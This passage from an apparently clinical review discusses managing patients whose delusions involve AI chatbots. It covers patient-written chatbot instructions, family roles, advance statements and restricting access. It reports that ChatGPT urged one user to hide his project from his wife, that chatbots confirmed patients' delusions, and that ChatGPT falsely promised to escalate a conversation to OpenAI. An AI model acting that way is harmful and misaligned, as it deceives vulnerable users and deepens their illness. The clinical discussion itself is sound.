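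The risk is greater when the delusion is about the AI itself, which Nicholls and colleagues describe as a distinctive feature of these cases. Someone who believes he has awakened a conscious being may take a flat denial from a new chat as evidence that the company is silencing it. For a patient with OCD, a second chatbot is another source of reassurance. Even when the answer is good, the patient is still relying on a chatbot to judge what is true. The exercise is probably best kept for patients who already have doubts, and done during an appointment so they can discuss the reply with the clinician.

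### Memory, instructions and limits

Switching off a chatbot's memory keeps old conversations from shaping new ones, but the memory may mean something to the patient. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe James, a technology worker who was using ChatGPT when it gained the ability to refer to previous conversations. He took this as a sign that he had helped create a sentient being, and felt he had to protect it and build a computer to house it. Someone like James could see deleting the memory as killing a friend. A clinician should ask what the patient thinks the memory is before suggesting that he erase it.

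The Straits Times' *Your chatbot isn't a therapist* describes a "speed bump" that clinicians at an academic medical centre say has helped some patients with obsessive or anxious thinking. The patient pastes in prepared instructions for the chatbot not to reassure him about particular worries. In DT Next's *Risky loops*, a shortened version of the article, the chatbot is also instructed to encourage him to sit with the distress until it passes. This resembles exposure and response prevention. The clinicians give no figures, and a patient who badly wants reassurance can delete the instructions in seconds. Their effect could also weaken in a long conversation, as with the companies' own safeguards.

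Limits on use are harder to ignore if the patient helps to choose them. They can apply only to certain hours or topics. The man at the window might agree not to use a chatbot after ten at night and never to discuss his neighbours or his tablets with it, but still ask it for recipes. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend combining such limits with better sleep, less alcohol or drug use and more human support.

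Treuer and Incze suggest reducing problematic use gradually, as clinicians do with some behavioural addictions. It is still unclear whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction, and nobody has compared gradual with sudden reduction. Tapering makes sense for a lonely person who would struggle without the company, but much less sense if the chatbot is encouraging someone to confront his neighbours tomorrow.

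### Involving family

Relatives can notice a relapse early and keep the patient company when he would otherwise be using the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest including them in safety planning and teaching them warning signs such as withdrawal and changes in mood. In the mushroom case, the man's family at first restricted his access to his laptop. When he came home from his first hospital stay, his partner told the mental health team, "we do not want him on ChatGPT", and he agreed to keep the restriction.

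The same role can damage a relationship. ChatGPT had encouraged James to play down his project by telling his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. If she had then demanded his phone, he might have concluded that she was a threat to the being he was protecting. The software developer's case is harder because her husband was part of her delusion. Asking him to monitor her conversations would have made her fear partly true. The clinician should ask the patient whom he trusts, and what that person may be told, before giving anyone this role.

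### A plan made in advance

Hamilton Morrin, who co-wrote the report on the man who took mushrooms, and colleagues have proposed a broader framework in *The Lancet Psychiatry* (2026). Mint quotes its four parts: "personalised instruction protocols, reflective check-ins, digital advance statements, and escalation safeguards". An earlier version, *Delusions by design* (2025), describes the aim as turning the chatbot into an "epistemic ally" that helps prevent a relapse.

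*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes a digital safety plan that the patient and clinical team would write together, modelled on the relapse-prevention plans that services already use.

- A **personalised instruction protocol** is a set of standing instructions that the patient gives the chatbot, ideally after writing them with a clinician. It can list the themes of his past delusions and his early warning signs, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if they return.
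- **Reflective check-ins** would interrupt a conversation so that the patient can take stock, for example by asking how he has slept and whether he has discussed the idea with anyone.
- A **digital advance statement** records, while he is well, how he wants the chatbot and other people to respond if he becomes ill. It can include an "anchoring message" from himself, to read when he is no longer sure what is real.
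- **Escalation safeguards** set out when the problem should pass from the chatbot to a person.

The sample below is invented. It imagines that the man at the window has recovered and is planning for a possible relapse.

> I have been ill before, and I became certain that my neighbours were signalling about me. My early signs are sleeping less than five hours, watching the windows and not answering my sister's calls. I have saved these instructions in my chatbot. If I mention signals, codes or being watched, you can say that it sounds frightening. Do not tell me it is true, look for patterns or help me investigate. Ask how I slept and suggest that I ring my sister. Never advise me to stop my medication. If I ask you to ignore these instructions, remind me that I wrote them when I was well. The next part is for my sister and my care team. If you notice two of these signs for two days, please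 ring the clinic. You may ask to see my recent chats about the neighbours, but not the rest. If I am ill, I would like to stop using chatbots for one week, and then decide with you what happens next. Please don't take my phone, because I need it to ring people. The last part is for me. You have been this sure before, and it passed. You don't have to settle it tonight.

The permission to intervene is the most promising part, because the patient may find it easier to accept a reminder he wrote himself than a warning a company added.

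There is little evidence for the framework. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposals on a narrative review that drew on about 15 cases, many of them from the press, and does not test them on patients. General-purpose chatbots may not follow the instructions reliably, particularly late in a long conversation. A list of old delusional themes could also lead the chatbot to bring them up when the patient hadn't, and it gives the company a record of the patient's illness.

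Escalation is the weakest part if it depends on the chatbot. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe the world's fate depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler calls this a false promise. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* proposes that clinical products pass worrying conversations to trained staff, but a general-purpose chatbot may have no such staff behind it. The sample statement therefore relies on the man's sister to ring the clinic.

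### Does separation work?

Restricting access to a chatbot resembles the traditional treatment for folie à deux, which was to separate the two people. That treatment has a mixed record. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. Doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of the 42 people who had acquired the delusion from someone else, and most of the others received medication. Twelve of the 42 had another psychiatric diagnosis, including six with schizophrenia, so some might have become ill anyway. The review mainly counts which treatments doctors used, so it can't show how well each one worked. But it rejects the idea that separation is enough by itself, and cites earlier reports that symptoms don't always disappear when a pair is apart.

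Individual reports support this. In *Folie à deux* (2005), Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that most patients need several treatments. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, by Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022), describes a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years. After doctors put them on different wards and gave them medication and supportive therapy, the mother recovered fully and the daughter partly. Srivastava and Borkar's *Folie a famille* (2010) describes a man with schizophrenia who had passed his persecutory delusions to his wife and three children. Their beliefs weakened during a temporary separation.

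The comparison also depends on which partner the patient resembles. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* describes twins who went to separate units and both took antipsychotics. The sister who had acquired the delusion from her twin improved significantly, while the one who had it first improved slowly. A patient who was already deluded when he first confided in a chatbot is more like the sister who had it first. Taking away the chatbot may stop it from making him worse, but the old cases give little reason to expect his delusion to fade. Separation should help more if the chatbot supplied most of the belief, as in some co-author cases.

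Isolation complicates the comparison further. In Arnone and colleagues' review, 27 of the 42 pairs were socially isolated. Separating such a pair at least brings each of them into contact with other people, such as ward staff, whereas a patient who loses his chatbot at home may have nobody else to talk to.

### Restricting access during acute illness

The mushroom case shows how a hospital might justify a restriction. Shah and Morrin compare the ban on ChatGPT to protecting an acutely ill patient from harsh noise and light. They recognise that the ban restricted the man's access to information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about using the chatbot, which seemed to be reinforcing his beliefs and undermining his treatment. The ban was also temporary, limited to chatbots and regularly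 reviewed. Once he was at home and able to reflect on the episode, the ban continued only with his consent.

It isn't clear that the ban helped. The Danish student kept using ChatGPT on his ward, where it went on confirming his ideas, and he still recovered in the following months. The two patients had different histories, so comparing them can't show whether a ban helps, but his case shows that a patient can recover without one in hospital.

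*Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) argues that restricting chatbot use is "unlikely to be effective or proportionate" because chatbots are now part of everyday life. It favours harm reduction, which accepts that people will use chatbots and tries to make this safer. The argument is about society as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a two-week restriction for one very ill patient. But it suggests that a restriction should be an exception with a clear reason, and even then there are several objections to it.

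Some patients would lose real support if a clinician took the chatbot away. Treuer and Incze accept that chatbots help many people, and their patient felt better and more understood in the early months of using one. Sapatkin reports that Morrin and colleagues speculate that a calm, predictable chatbot might draw a person's attention away from threatening voices. A clinician can find out what the chatbot provides and arrange a substitute before taking it away, as the 19-year-old's team did with the social anxiety group. A weekly group won't be enough, though, if he mainly needs someone to talk to in the middle of the night.

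A ban can also damage trust, particularly if the patient has just admitted how much he uses the chatbot. Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology that clinicians should "meet people where they're at" and help them with the chatbots they already use. A clinician who needs to impose a restriction can explain the specific harm behind it, such as the refused tablets, and tell the patient what would end the restriction.

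The concern about coercion is harder to answer. A psychiatrist who controls what a detained patient can read could also cut him off from accurate information about his rights or his medication. The restriction should cover only what is causing harm, and staff should help him find accurate information elsewhere. It should also depend on whether he has the capacity to decide about using the chatbot. A patient who understands the risks may keep using a chatbot that his doctor considers harmful, just as the man who took mushrooms was later free to refuse olanzapine.

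Finally, a patient may keep using the chatbot in secret. Doctors can put two sisters on separate wards, but a patient can reach a chatbot from any borrowed phone, and a hidden conversation is more dangerous than one he is willing to show. A clinician can't prevent this outside hospital, but she can tell him in advance that if he breaks the agreement and tells her, they will read the conversation together and she won't extend the restriction.
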